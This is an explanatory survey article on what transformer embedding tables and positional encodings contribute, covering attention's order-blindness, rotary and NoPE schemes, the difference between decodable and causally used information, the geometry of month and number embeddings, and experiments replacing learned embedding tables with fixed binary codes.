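# What embedding and positional-encoding layers contribute to a transformer's behaviour, and how far they can be read

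## How text and word order enter a transformer

A transformer is a type of neural network that turns a sequence of items into a sequence of vectors and then revises those vectors layer by layer. Researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, and it now underlies nearly every large language model. Such a model takes in text and scores every entry in its vocabulary on how well it would fit as the next piece. To do this, the network needs the text in numerical form and information about word order. The embedding table supplies a vector for each piece of text, and a positional encoding (any device that tells the network where the pieces stand) supplies the order.

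### From text to scores

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an integer identifier. It might cut "dog bites man" into three tokens with the identifiers 310, 4127 and 88 (invented numbers). The identifiers are only labels, so token 311 need have nothing in common with token 310. Tokenisers typically merge a space onto the front of the word that follows it, so the same word can reach the network as quite different inputs. For example, "Ralph" can be a single token in mid-sentence but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

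The embedding table, written W_E, is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2. Each row is a list of numbers, hundreds in a small model and thousands or more in a large one. Training sets these numbers along with all the other weights. The network uses the identifiers as row numbers and copies out rows 310, 4127 and 88. This lookup involves no computation, and the token "dog" gets the same row wherever it occurs.

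Each copied row becomes the starting value of a residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Call the starting value h_0. A standard layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (MLP), and each part adds to the stream:

h′ = h_0 + Attn(h_0)

h_1 = h′ + MLP(h′)

The next layer does the same to h_1. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that after any number of layers, the stream equals h_0 plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added. So the token's row stays in the sum at every layer. A later layer can still add something that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

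Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. Each attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head has its own weight matrices. From the vector h_i at position i, a head computes a query q_i = W_Q h_i, a key k_i = W_K h_i and a value v_i = W_V h_i, all of them much shorter than h_i (often 64 or 128 numbers). The score that position i gives to position j is a product of a query and a key:

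s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head

where d_head is the length of the query. A function called softmax turns all the scores for position i into positive weights A_ij that add up to one. In the field's jargon, position i "attends" to the positions with large weights. The head then takes the weighted mix of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

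Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two separable things. The matrices W_Q and W_K affect the score only through their product, the query-key weights, which determine where the head takes information from. The product of W_O and W_V, the output-value weights, determines what the head takes from a position it attends to and how that changes the stream at the destination. At "bites", for instance, a head's query-key weights might give a high score to a noun that could be the subject, while its output-value weights copy over whether that noun is singular.

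The MLP works on each position separately, so any information about "dog" that it uses at "bites" must have come through attention. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W_1 that increases its number of entries (typically fourfold), applies a simple non-linear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a matrix W_2 that restores the original number of entries.

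Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. In the common version, the network subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division makes the weights harder to interpret because the divisor depends on the whole vector. A token's embedding row can therefore count for more or less in a later layer, depending on what else has been added to the residual stream.

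After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at each position into logits, one score per vocabulary token. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The logits at "man" are the model's prediction of what follows "dog bites man". Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying, and others learn two separate matrices.

### Why plain attention cannot see order

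In the score formula, i and j only say whose query meets whose key. Their values, first or third, appear nowhere in it. Suppose that a head in the first layer gives, from "bites", a score of 2 to "dog", 1 to "man" and 0 to "bites" itself. The softmax then yields these weights:

| Sentence | Causal mask | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "bites" | Weight on "man" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog bites man | no | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
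| man bites dog | no | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| dog bites man | yes | 0.88 | 0.12 | – |
| man bites dog | yes | – | 0.27 | 0.73 |

In the top two rows, every position may attend to every other. The weights and values are the same for both sentences, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so "dog", "bites" and "man" each get the same vector in both. The layer's output for the second sentence is the output for the first with the rows swapped, and a reader could not work out from those vectors who bit whom.

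In the general proof, the input vectors are the rows of a matrix X, and a permutation matrix P reorders them. The score matrix S then becomes PSPᵀ, and the values V become PV. Softmax acts on each row separately, so the weights A become PAPᵀ. The output is therefore PAPᵀPV, which equals PAV because PᵀP is the identity. This is the original output in the new order. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states this property, called permutation equivariance, as a theorem. The MLP preserves it because it treats each position alike. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the result to all layers by induction and concludes that a transformer with no positional signal cannot do any task on which the loss depends on word order.

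That claim is too strong as worded, because the proof requires every position to attend to every other. Most language models have a causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. (Without it, a model in training to predict the next token could copy that token.) The bottom two rows of the table show the mask's effect. The position of "bites" can attend to "dog" in "dog bites man" and to "man" in "man bites dog", so the vector for "bites" differs between the two sentences. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) gives the formal version, a proposition that masked self-attention is not permutation-equivariant.

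A single masked layer without positional encoding cannot distinguish every word order, however. In the first layer, the last position attends to the same three vectors in "dog bites man" as in "bites dog man", so it gets the same result. The difference can reach that position only in the second layer, because by then the vector at "bites" contains information from "dog" in the first sentence but not in the second.

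In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) tested both halves of this account by training models without a position signal. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model's predictions are better. Among causal models with 1.3 billion parameters, the one without a position signal reached 13.10, only slightly worse than the 13.05 of one with trained position vectors. They then tried masked language models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides and so have no causal mask. Without that mask, the model that lacked a position signal failed to learn well and got stuck at 147.18, while the one with position vectors reached 4.06.

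### Three ways in which position enters

Models with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2, add a trained vector for each position to the embedding of the token there, so h_0 already combines token identity and position. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on how far apart their tokens are. With no positional encoding (NoPE), a model or layer receives no explicit position signal and can get position information only from the causal mask and other layers.

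Rotary encoding acts inside every attention layer that uses it. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) explains that it adds nothing to the input. It therefore doesn't belong in lists of "input embeddings", where it often appears. In a rotary model, h_0 is just the token's row of the embedding matrix, so "dog" starts with the same vector in first place and in third. The rotation changes which positions a head attends to but usually leaves the values unchanged, so position enters the residual stream only indirectly, through which values the heads mix.

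Other schemes adjust the attention scores directly instead of changing the vectors. ALiBi, for example, which the open model BLOOM uses, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. But by Li's count, rotary encoding has been the usual choice for openly published language models since 2022. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, list Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 among the models that apply it in every attention layer. They also describe a trend towards hybrids such as SmolLM3 and Command R7B, which use rotary encoding in most layers and no positional encoding in the rest.

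Kimi K3 goes further and gives no explicit position signal to its global attention layers, which alternate with other layers that favour recent tokens. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) argue that in such hybrids the neighbouring layers pass on a signal of distance, so the NoPE layers get position information from more than the mask. The schemes used in closed models are often unpublished. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's, and Li leaves the entry blank rather than guess from earlier GPT models.

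### Visible, decodable, used

The claim that a model "represents" the position of each token can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The structure may be *visible in the weights*, so that an investigator can find it without running the model, for example by seeing that neighbouring rows of a position table resemble each other. The information may be *decodable from the activations*. To test this, an investigator runs the model on text, records the hidden states and trains a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a property from those states. If the probe does well on new text, the hidden states contain the information. The model may also *use* the information, meaning that its output would change if the information were different, but only an intervention can show this.

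Haviv and colleagues studied models without positional encoding, which have no position table to inspect. By the middle layers, a probe could still predict a token's absolute position about as well as in a model with trained position vectors. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers shuffled the tokens before a chosen point, and the loss there rose from about 4 to about 11. They took this as proof that it did. The result proves that the model depends on word order, but it is weaker evidence that the model depends on absolute position, because shuffling also destroys phrases and the relations between neighbouring words.

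More precise interventions work inside the network. Ablation removes a component, or replaces it with an average, and measures how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding one from another run, to test whether that vector causes a difference in output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used both methods, along with probes, on small two-layer models that predict closing brackets in nested strings. In the harder versions of the task, a probe recovered the nesting depth from the residual stream fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67, but ablating the directions it had found did not hurt the model's performance. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared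 with 0.014 for a random link. The patching results were consistent with this. Inserting clean vectors into a run on corrupted input restored none of the lost performance before the second attention layer and all of it afterwards.

When the same team intervened on queries and keys, they found that the depth and distance directions do help to compute where attention goes. Their earlier finding that depth was decodable but unused therefore applied only to the place where they had first intervened. A vector can also matter when a probe recovers little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models trained to count objects, patching some middle-layer vectors flipped the answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count from them.

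Patching can also separate rival explanations if the second run is well chosen. Enouen and Galhotra give a model a text that places objects in lettered boxes and ask where one object is. They write the second text so that the model should answer with a different letter depending on whether the patched-in vector encodes a position in the list, the object's name, or a direct pointer to the answer.

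The last tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units at a time. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the activations, called a sparse autoencoder feature. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, but that doesn't establish that the model uses them. Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" more strictly, for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features and ablated different groups of them. They found that how closely a feature aligned with the probe was not enough to determine whether the model used it.

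## What the token embedding table stores

The rows of the embedding table start as random numbers, and training adjusts them only to improve the model's predictions. A single entry in the row for "April" usually means nothing by itself, so researchers look at which rows lie close together, what shape a group of rows forms, and whether a probe can predict a property of a token from its row alone. The most detailed explanation of why such structure appears comes from models much simpler than a transformer, and it applies only partly to W_E.

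### Why the months form a circle

Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector per word, based only on which words occur near each other, and have no further layers. Other researchers had found that inside large language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses word-embedding models to explain this shape.

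The explanation begins with counting. Let P_i be the probability of word i, and let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short window (up to 16 words apart in the experiments). If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* measures the departure from that value:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

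Every entry lies between −2 and 2. It is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance. A pair three times as common as chance gets (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

The next step gets from the matrix to vectors. A 2025 result by Karkada and others shows that word2vec's training comes close to solving a simpler problem, which is to find one vector per word so that the dot product of any two vectors matches their entry in M*. The solution uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector here is a pattern, with one number per word, that the matrix stretches without changing its shape, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. A model with d numbers per vector keeps the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The k-th coordinate of word i is then

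w_ik = √λ_k · φ_k(i)

where φ_k(i) is the value of pattern k at word i and λ_k is its eigenvalue. Strong regularities in the text therefore get large coordinates, and weak ones drop out when the model runs out of dimensions.

The argument so far applies to any words. For the months of the year, Karkada and colleagues also assume that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, which they call translation symmetry. January and February then have the same entry in M* as June and July. In the part of M* that covers the months, each row is the row above shifted by one place. Such a matrix is circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves (sines and cosines).

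A case with four seasons is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that a season's entry in M* is 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring season and 0.2 with the opposite one (invented values). The row for winter, in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, is then (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5). Four patterns solve the problem:

- The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2.
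- The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) also has eigenvalue 0.8, because it is the same wave a season later.
- The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2.

After scaling each pattern to length one and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue, the seasons have these coordinates:

| Season | Constant (2.2) | First wave (0.8) | Second wave (0.8) | Alternating (0.2) |
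| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0.74 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | 0.74 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0.74 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

These vectors give the correct dot products. For winter and spring, for example, 0.74 × 0.74 − 0.22 × 0.22 is 0.5. Researchers usually centre the vectors before plotting them by subtracting their average, which removes the constant column. The two columns with eigenvalue 0.8 are then the largest, and they place the seasons on a circle of radius 0.63 in calendar order. The alternating column raises winter and summer a little and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. The months form the same saddle, which researchers call a "Pringle" after the crisp.

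Historical years need a different calculation because they lie on a line with two ends. Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of two years in Wikipedia falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between them, and for that case they could solve for the eigenvectors exactly. These are again waves, with amplitudes

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²))

where k_n is the frequency of the n-th wave and σ sets how quickly co-occurrence fades. The amplitude shrinks as the frequency grows, so the slowest waves dominate. The first two draw an open, bent curve from the earliest year to the latest, and the faster ones add ripples to it. Vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia follow these curves closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss those years that the symmetry fails there.

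Real co-occurrence matrices also have many negative eigenvalues, but the basic version of the theory assumes they have none. Karkada and colleagues' predictions match the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves but usually miss the overall scale, and they attribute the error in scale to this assumption. They also extend the proof to cover negative eigenvalues.

### Why the circle survives without the months' own counts

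The researchers tested whether the circle came only from counts of months near other months. They took the Wikipedia matrix for 25,000 words and set every entry between two months to zero, the value for unrelated words. With 1,000 numbers per vector, the months still formed a circle in the right order, which suggests that the circle doesn't depend on those counts alone. The study's abstract describes such a test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but the experiment deleted no sentences.

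The information about the order of the months came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so each month has its own pattern of co-occurrence with seasonal words. A matrix with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the calendar order. The order was lost when the researchers replaced those ten words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

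With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the model keeps only patterns that many words share, such as season. The vectors could reproduce the artificial zeros if they had enough dimensions for every pattern in the matrix. The eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from shifts along a line or circle to other symmetries. Storan and colleagues assume that a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, acts on a family of words without changing M*. They prove that the word vectors then consist of the group's irreducible representations, the basic matrices from which one can build all its other matrix descriptions. For shifts around a cycle, such as the months, these are sines and cosines.

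The new test case is music, where the 24 major and minor triads have a richer symmetry because a musician can transpose a chord (move all its notes by the same interval) or invert it, which turns major into minor. In 371 Bach chorales, a version of M* with exactly this symmetry and only 19 free values explained 82% of the variation in the measured matrix. The theory then predicts one circle of major chords interleaved with one of minor chords, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means the same direction).

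The theorems in both studies are about word-embedding models, but the evidence on language models comes from vectors that layers had already processed. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is April" and recorded the residual stream after each layer. Storan and colleagues reanalysed vectors for 188 stars and constellations from layer 72 of Mistral Large 2, and found patterns close to those their theory predicts for points on a sphere. They state that applying their theorems to such activations rests on an empirical premise. They also reproduced the sphere from the text of four star guides, but this is weaker support for the premise than it looks, because they picked those guides out of 24 astronomy books for having co-occurrence that tracked distance in the sky.

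Each row of the token embedding table has to serve every sense of its token, just as a word2vec vector has to serve every sense of its word. "May" is both a month and a verb, and its single word2vec vector lies off the circle formed by the other months, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they fitted the plane of the months. In Gemma, the distortion fades over the layers if the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month.

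### Number tokens

The best direct evidence about what the input table stores is for numbers. Many tokenisers give each short number its own token, and so its own row in the table. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, put GPT-2-XL's rows for 0 to 520 in numerical order and applied a Fourier transform to each column. This measures how strongly the column's values rise and fall with each period. A column with a period of 10, for example, has similar values for 3, 13 and 23. Periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, and other pre-trained models showed similar peaks.

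Such waves could help with addition. After the team fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums such as "Put together 15 and 93", it got 99.74% of new ones right. Its later layers solved two easier problems and combined the results. The MLPs mainly raised the scores of all numbers near the answer, 108, while attention mainly favoured numbers with the right remainder, such as even numbers or numbers ending in 8. Filtering the fast waves out of the output of both parts reduced accuracy to 27%, and filtering out the slow waves instead reduced it to 6%.

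Those filters acted on the layers' outputs, so they show how the model computes a sum but not what the embedding table contributes. In a second experiment, the team trained a smaller GPT-2 on addition from random weights, and it reached 53.95% accuracy. They then repeated the training with the pre-trained embedding table frozen and all other weights starting from random values, and the model reached 100% with each of five random seeds. The table must therefore hold something that makes addition much easier to learn. This may not be the periodic structure, because the team transplanted whole rows, which also group numbers by size.

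In *Convergent Evolution*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found Fourier peaks in every system trained on natural text that they examined, including transformers, other language models and classical word embeddings. The peaks also appeared in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. Since the peaks can appear without a model, the team used a harder test, a linear probe that predicts a number's remainder after division from its row in the embedding table. They scored the probe with Cohen's κ, on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

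A simple rule shows how a peak can exist without a readable remainder. Give each number n a single coordinate:

e(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (the rest of n)

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, all numbers up to 999 that end in 3 fall between 15 and 18, and those that end in 4 fall between 20 and 23. A probe can divide the line into ten stretches, one for each last digit. With B = 31, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 land at 15, 46 and 77, while 4, 14 and 24 land at 20, 51 and 82. The last digits are now interleaved along the whole line, so a probe can't separate them into ten stretches. The Fourier peak at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on the average position of each last digit, and these averages are still 5 apart. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to work, because the spread within each class can exceed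 the distance between the classes.

To find out where readable remainders come from, they trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and altered one thing at a time. The Fourier peaks survived every change, while the score for the last digit varied widely:

| Training condition | κ for the last digit |
| --- | --- |
| Transformer, unaltered text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers within reach of each other | 77.2 |
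| Context cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number within reach of another | 45.0 |
| Context cut to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| word2vec on the same text | 29.3 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | chance |
| LSTM (an older type of network) on unaltered text | chance |

The comparison with word2vec shows that co-occurrence of nearby pairs explains only part of the last-digit information in the table. Word2vec's vectors contain some of this information, but those of a transformer trained on the same text contain far more. Much of the difference seems to come from longer contexts and from numbers that appear together. Architecture also matters. The LSTM's table had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer's, but a probe on it was useless. Adding residual connections to the same LSTM raised the probe's score to 39. All these networks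 used weight tying, so part of the structure may serve the output scores.

The result also holds in pre-trained language models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, where probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. In the small models trained for the study, probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance, so the embedding table reflects the decimal system rather than division in general.

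Training on arithmetic alone can create the same structure, depending on how the tokeniser splits numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. Probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 became nearly perfect when the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, but stayed near chance when every number and every sum fitted in one token. In a multi-token sum, the last token of the answer is the sum of the last tokens of the numbers being added, with any thousand dropped. The network therefore has to learn addition that wraps around at 1,000, which single-token sums don't require. The base also matters, since training in base 15 produced readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15.

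Some evidence suggests that this structure helps a model. The model trained on unaltered text learned sums of six and nine digits markedly faster than the one trained on text with randomly drawn numbers. But the two models differed in all their weights, so the comparison does not isolate the table's effect.

### Spelling, typography and frequency

A number's remainder after division by ten is its last digit, so the probes recover part of a token's spelling from its row. Because the network receives only an identifier for each token, not its characters, it must have learned the digit from how the token is used in text.

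*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) found that the rows nearest to an ordinary word's row were typically typographic variants of the same word, with a capital letter, a leading space or a leading punctuation mark. It compared rows by the cosine similarity of their centred vectors in six open models of 135 million to 671 billion parameters, and the pattern appeared both with and without weight tying. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the five nearest neighbours of "run" were all such variants, and "running", "runner" and "ran" were missing from the list. By a strict, hand-made list of related forms, fewer than 30% of the ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same word family.

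The co-occurrence theory suggests that "Run" and "run" are close in the table because they appear in nearly the same contexts, rather than because they share letters. They need not ever appear together, just as neighbouring months are close because they share seasonal words. "Running" appears in different grammatical contexts. A table that grouped tokens by their letters would also put "nation" next to "notion", as does the fixed byte-based code that Shravan proposes as a replacement for the learned table. Typographic neighbours are thus evidence of shared usage, and they do not by themselves show that a probe could spell a word from its row.

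Word frequency also affects the table. Shravan centres the vectors because Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that word embeddings share a large common direction, and that their few strongest components reflect how common a word is more than what it means. Without centring, two rows can look alike just because both contain the common direction.

A row's norm, or length, is less directly related to frequency, and a long row is not a reliable sign of a common token. M* compares each pair with what the two words' frequencies alone would produce, so the theory gives no general reason for common words to have longer vectors. In a model without weight tying, however, a row gets a learning signal only when its token occurs in the text, so the row of an undertrained token stays close to its random starting point. For tokens that do occur, what they predict can matter as much as how often they appear.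 Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, analysed a one-layer attention model that sorts texts into two classes. After a single training step, each row had moved along the output direction in proportion to the token's signed frequency, which counts occurrences in one class as positive and in the other as negative. The row of a word that is equally common in both classes would therefore hardly move, however frequent the word is.

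### How smooth the table is

Interpreting a row by its neighbours assumes that nearby rows are alike and that distance means much the same thing throughout the table. Many methods also assume that the rows lie on or near a manifold, a space that looks flat up close and has a definite number of dimensions, like the two-dimensional surface of the Earth. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested the manifold assumption on the embedding tables of four open models.

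Their test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a chosen token. Doubling r doubles the count if the tokens are spread evenly along a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. A plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is then a straight line with slope d. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53. If the slope changes significantly as r grows, the test rejects the hypothesis that the neighbourhood is smooth and gently curved. A second, looser version allows for shapes such as a rope, which looks three-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from far away. The slope may then fall as r grows, and the test rejects only if it rises. Robinson and colleagues call such a shape a fibre bundle.

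| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle (small r, large r) | Middle half of dimension estimates (small r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 20 to 531 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096 throughout |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 9 to 220 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 2 to 235 |

The rejections amount to roughly one token in a thousand, although the abstract calls them frequent. One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that the whole table is a gently curved manifold, but passing the test doesn't show that a token has a smooth neighbourhood. The estimated dimensions in the last column may matter more in practice. In three of the models, they differ enormously from token to token, so the table has dense and sparse regions and no single dimension describes it.

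Any finite set of points fits on some smooth surface if the surface can bend sharply enough. The test's result therefore depends on how much bending it allows, and Robinson and colleagues set that limit by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. Many of the tokens that failed can only begin a word or are fragments of words. Some have several uses, such as "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb. The team suggests that multiple meanings cause the irregularities, much as "May" lies off the circle of months, but the test cannot identify a cause.

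They also predict that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable answers. They support this with a theorem about generic transformers, which means nearly all transformers in a mathematical sense, so a trained network could be an exception. Their own small-distance estimates of dimension put two of the four models outside the theorem's conditions. They did not measure the stability of any model's answers, and leave that to future experiments.

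The varying density is a problem for explanations by nearest neighbours. Every token has ten nearest neighbours, even if none of them is close, and one token's tenth neighbour may be nearer than another's first. Readers can't see this unless the list includes distances. Given Shravan's findings, the top neighbours may also all be respellings of the token, which tell a reader little about what else the row holds. For example, "run" could lie next to "Run" in two models whose rows differ in every other respect.

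Irregularities in the embedding space are less of a problem for explanations based on directions. Projecting a row onto a direction only takes a weighted sum of the row's entries, which doesn't require a smooth surface, though Robinson and colleagues doubt that it does what researchers intend, since the surrounding space may be irregular. Fu and colleagues' probes found the last digits of numbers they had not been trained on, which is good evidence for those directions whatever the shape of the surrounding space. The irregularities do weaken the case for generalising from one token to its neighbours, so a direction that works for the numbers up to 999 needs a new test before anyone relies on it for "dozen" or "VII".

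## Whether input vectors need to carry meaning

Each row of the embedding table identifies a token, because no other token has the same row. A row can also describe its token, because training tends to give similar rows to tokens that people use in similar ways. The circles and waves found in learned tables are part of this description, but a language model may not need them at the input, since later layers might work out the same facts from an identifier alone. Researchers have tested this by building models whose input vectors identify tokens but aren't trained to describe them.

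### Replacing the table with a 16-bit code

Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, trained five models of 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion next-token predictions. One had an ordinary learned embedding table, while the other four received each token's identifier as a binary number that stayed fixed during training.

The vocabulary had 49,152 tokens. Fifteen binary digits can distinguish only 32,768 tokens and sixteen can distinguish 65,536, so sixteen is the minimum. Digit j of token t is

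c_j(t) = ⌊t / 2^j⌋ mod 2, for j = 0 to 15

If "dog" had the identifier 310, its sixteen-digit binary code would have ones in places 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 and zeros elsewhere, since 310 = 256 + 32 + 16 + 4 + 2. The network takes 2,048 numbers per token, so the sixteen digits are repeated 128 times, which adds no information. Token 311 would have the same code as "dog" except in place 0, even if the two tokens were unrelated.

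This restricts what the first layer can do. Let b_j be the sum of all the columns of a weight matrix W that receive digit j. Then, leaving normalisation aside,

W x(310) = b_1 + b_2 + b_4 + b_5 + b_8

All other tokens with a one in place 8 also get b_8, so training can't adjust the response to "dog" alone. Queries and keys have the same limitation. Apart from normalisation and rotary encoding, a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, one for each pair of digits, determines how much more a first-layer head attends to one token than another. Such a head can't simply attend to nouns, because nouns have no digit in common. The MLP is non-linear and can respond to combinations of digits, so a description of the token can begin to form there.

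Of the four models with fixed codes, the first used the plain code and each of the others changed one thing. The second scrambled the code with a fixed, reversible rule, which changed which tokens shared digits. The third added a layer, which used about two-thirds of the saved parameters. The fourth scaled each code vector down to the length that learned rows have at the start of training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on four tests. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. In the other three it chooses an answer: the likeliest of four continuations in HellaSwag, the better of two solutions to an everyday physical problem in PIQA, and the answer to a school science question in ARC-Easy.

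| Input | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned table | 47.72 | 57.79 | 72.69 | 66.04 |
| Plain code | 42.75 | 52.40 | 70.51 | 61.53 |
| Scrambled code | 42.29 | 51.44 | 71.16 | 60.73 |
| Plain code, extra layer | 42.85 | 52.85 | 70.46 | 63.47 |
| Rescaled code | 44.52 | 53.34 | 71.49 | 64.39 |

All four fixed-code models learned a great deal, given that guessing would score 25% on HellaSwag, 50% on PIQA and almost nothing on LAMBADA. The model with a learned table still scored higher on every test shown, by 3 to 5 points on LAMBADA, 4 to 6 on HellaSwag and only 1 to 2 on PIQA. Bochkov concludes that learned rows are useful for these abilities but not necessary.

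Part of the deficit comes from the length of the vectors rather than their lack of meaning. A plain code with eight ones has length √(128 × 8) = 32, while a learned row starts with a length of about 0.9. Adding an update of a given size to the residual stream changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. This may be why rescaling raised LAMBADA accuracy by about 1.8 points, both near the halfway mark and at the end. The extra layer barely changed the LAMBADA score, so one more layer does not make up for the missing rows on that test.

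The learned table's lead on LAMBADA also grew between 48 billion and 100 billion predictions, from 3.3 to 5.0 points over the plain fixed code and from 1.5 to 3.2 points over the rescaled one.

Bochkov trained each model only once, so it's unclear how much each gap would change with another random seed. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, all five models scored 25 or 26%, which is what guessing gives. The experiment therefore can't show whether fixed codes would hamper the kind of knowledge MMLU tests. SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of similar size trained on about 11 trillion tokens, scored 48% in Bochkov's own evaluation, so these abilities seem to need far more training than his models had.

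Bochkov's models also kept a trained output matrix with about 100 million parameters and one vector per token, so each model still learned a separate description of every token and used it for prediction. The plain code may also carry a little information. Many tokenisers build their vocabulary by merging frequent pairs and number the tokens in the order of merging, so a low identifier often means a common token. Comparing the plain code with frozen random codes of the same length would help to isolate the effect of the digits, and he lists this as an open experiment.

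These results concern models that learn to work without a learned embedding table, and are weak evidence about models trained with one. GPT-2's layers adapted to its embedding rows during training, so replacing those rows with binary codes afterwards would presumably ruin its predictions.

### The claim that frozen inputs do better

At a smaller scale, the learned table had no visible advantage. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) trained models of about half a billion parameters with three random seeds per design. The average perplexity on new text was 2.44 with a learned table, 2.36 with the plain code and 2.39 with a scrambled code. Runs of the same design differed by almost 5%, more than the 3% between the best and worst averages, so the study doesn't establish that the codes are better than the table or that they are equally good.

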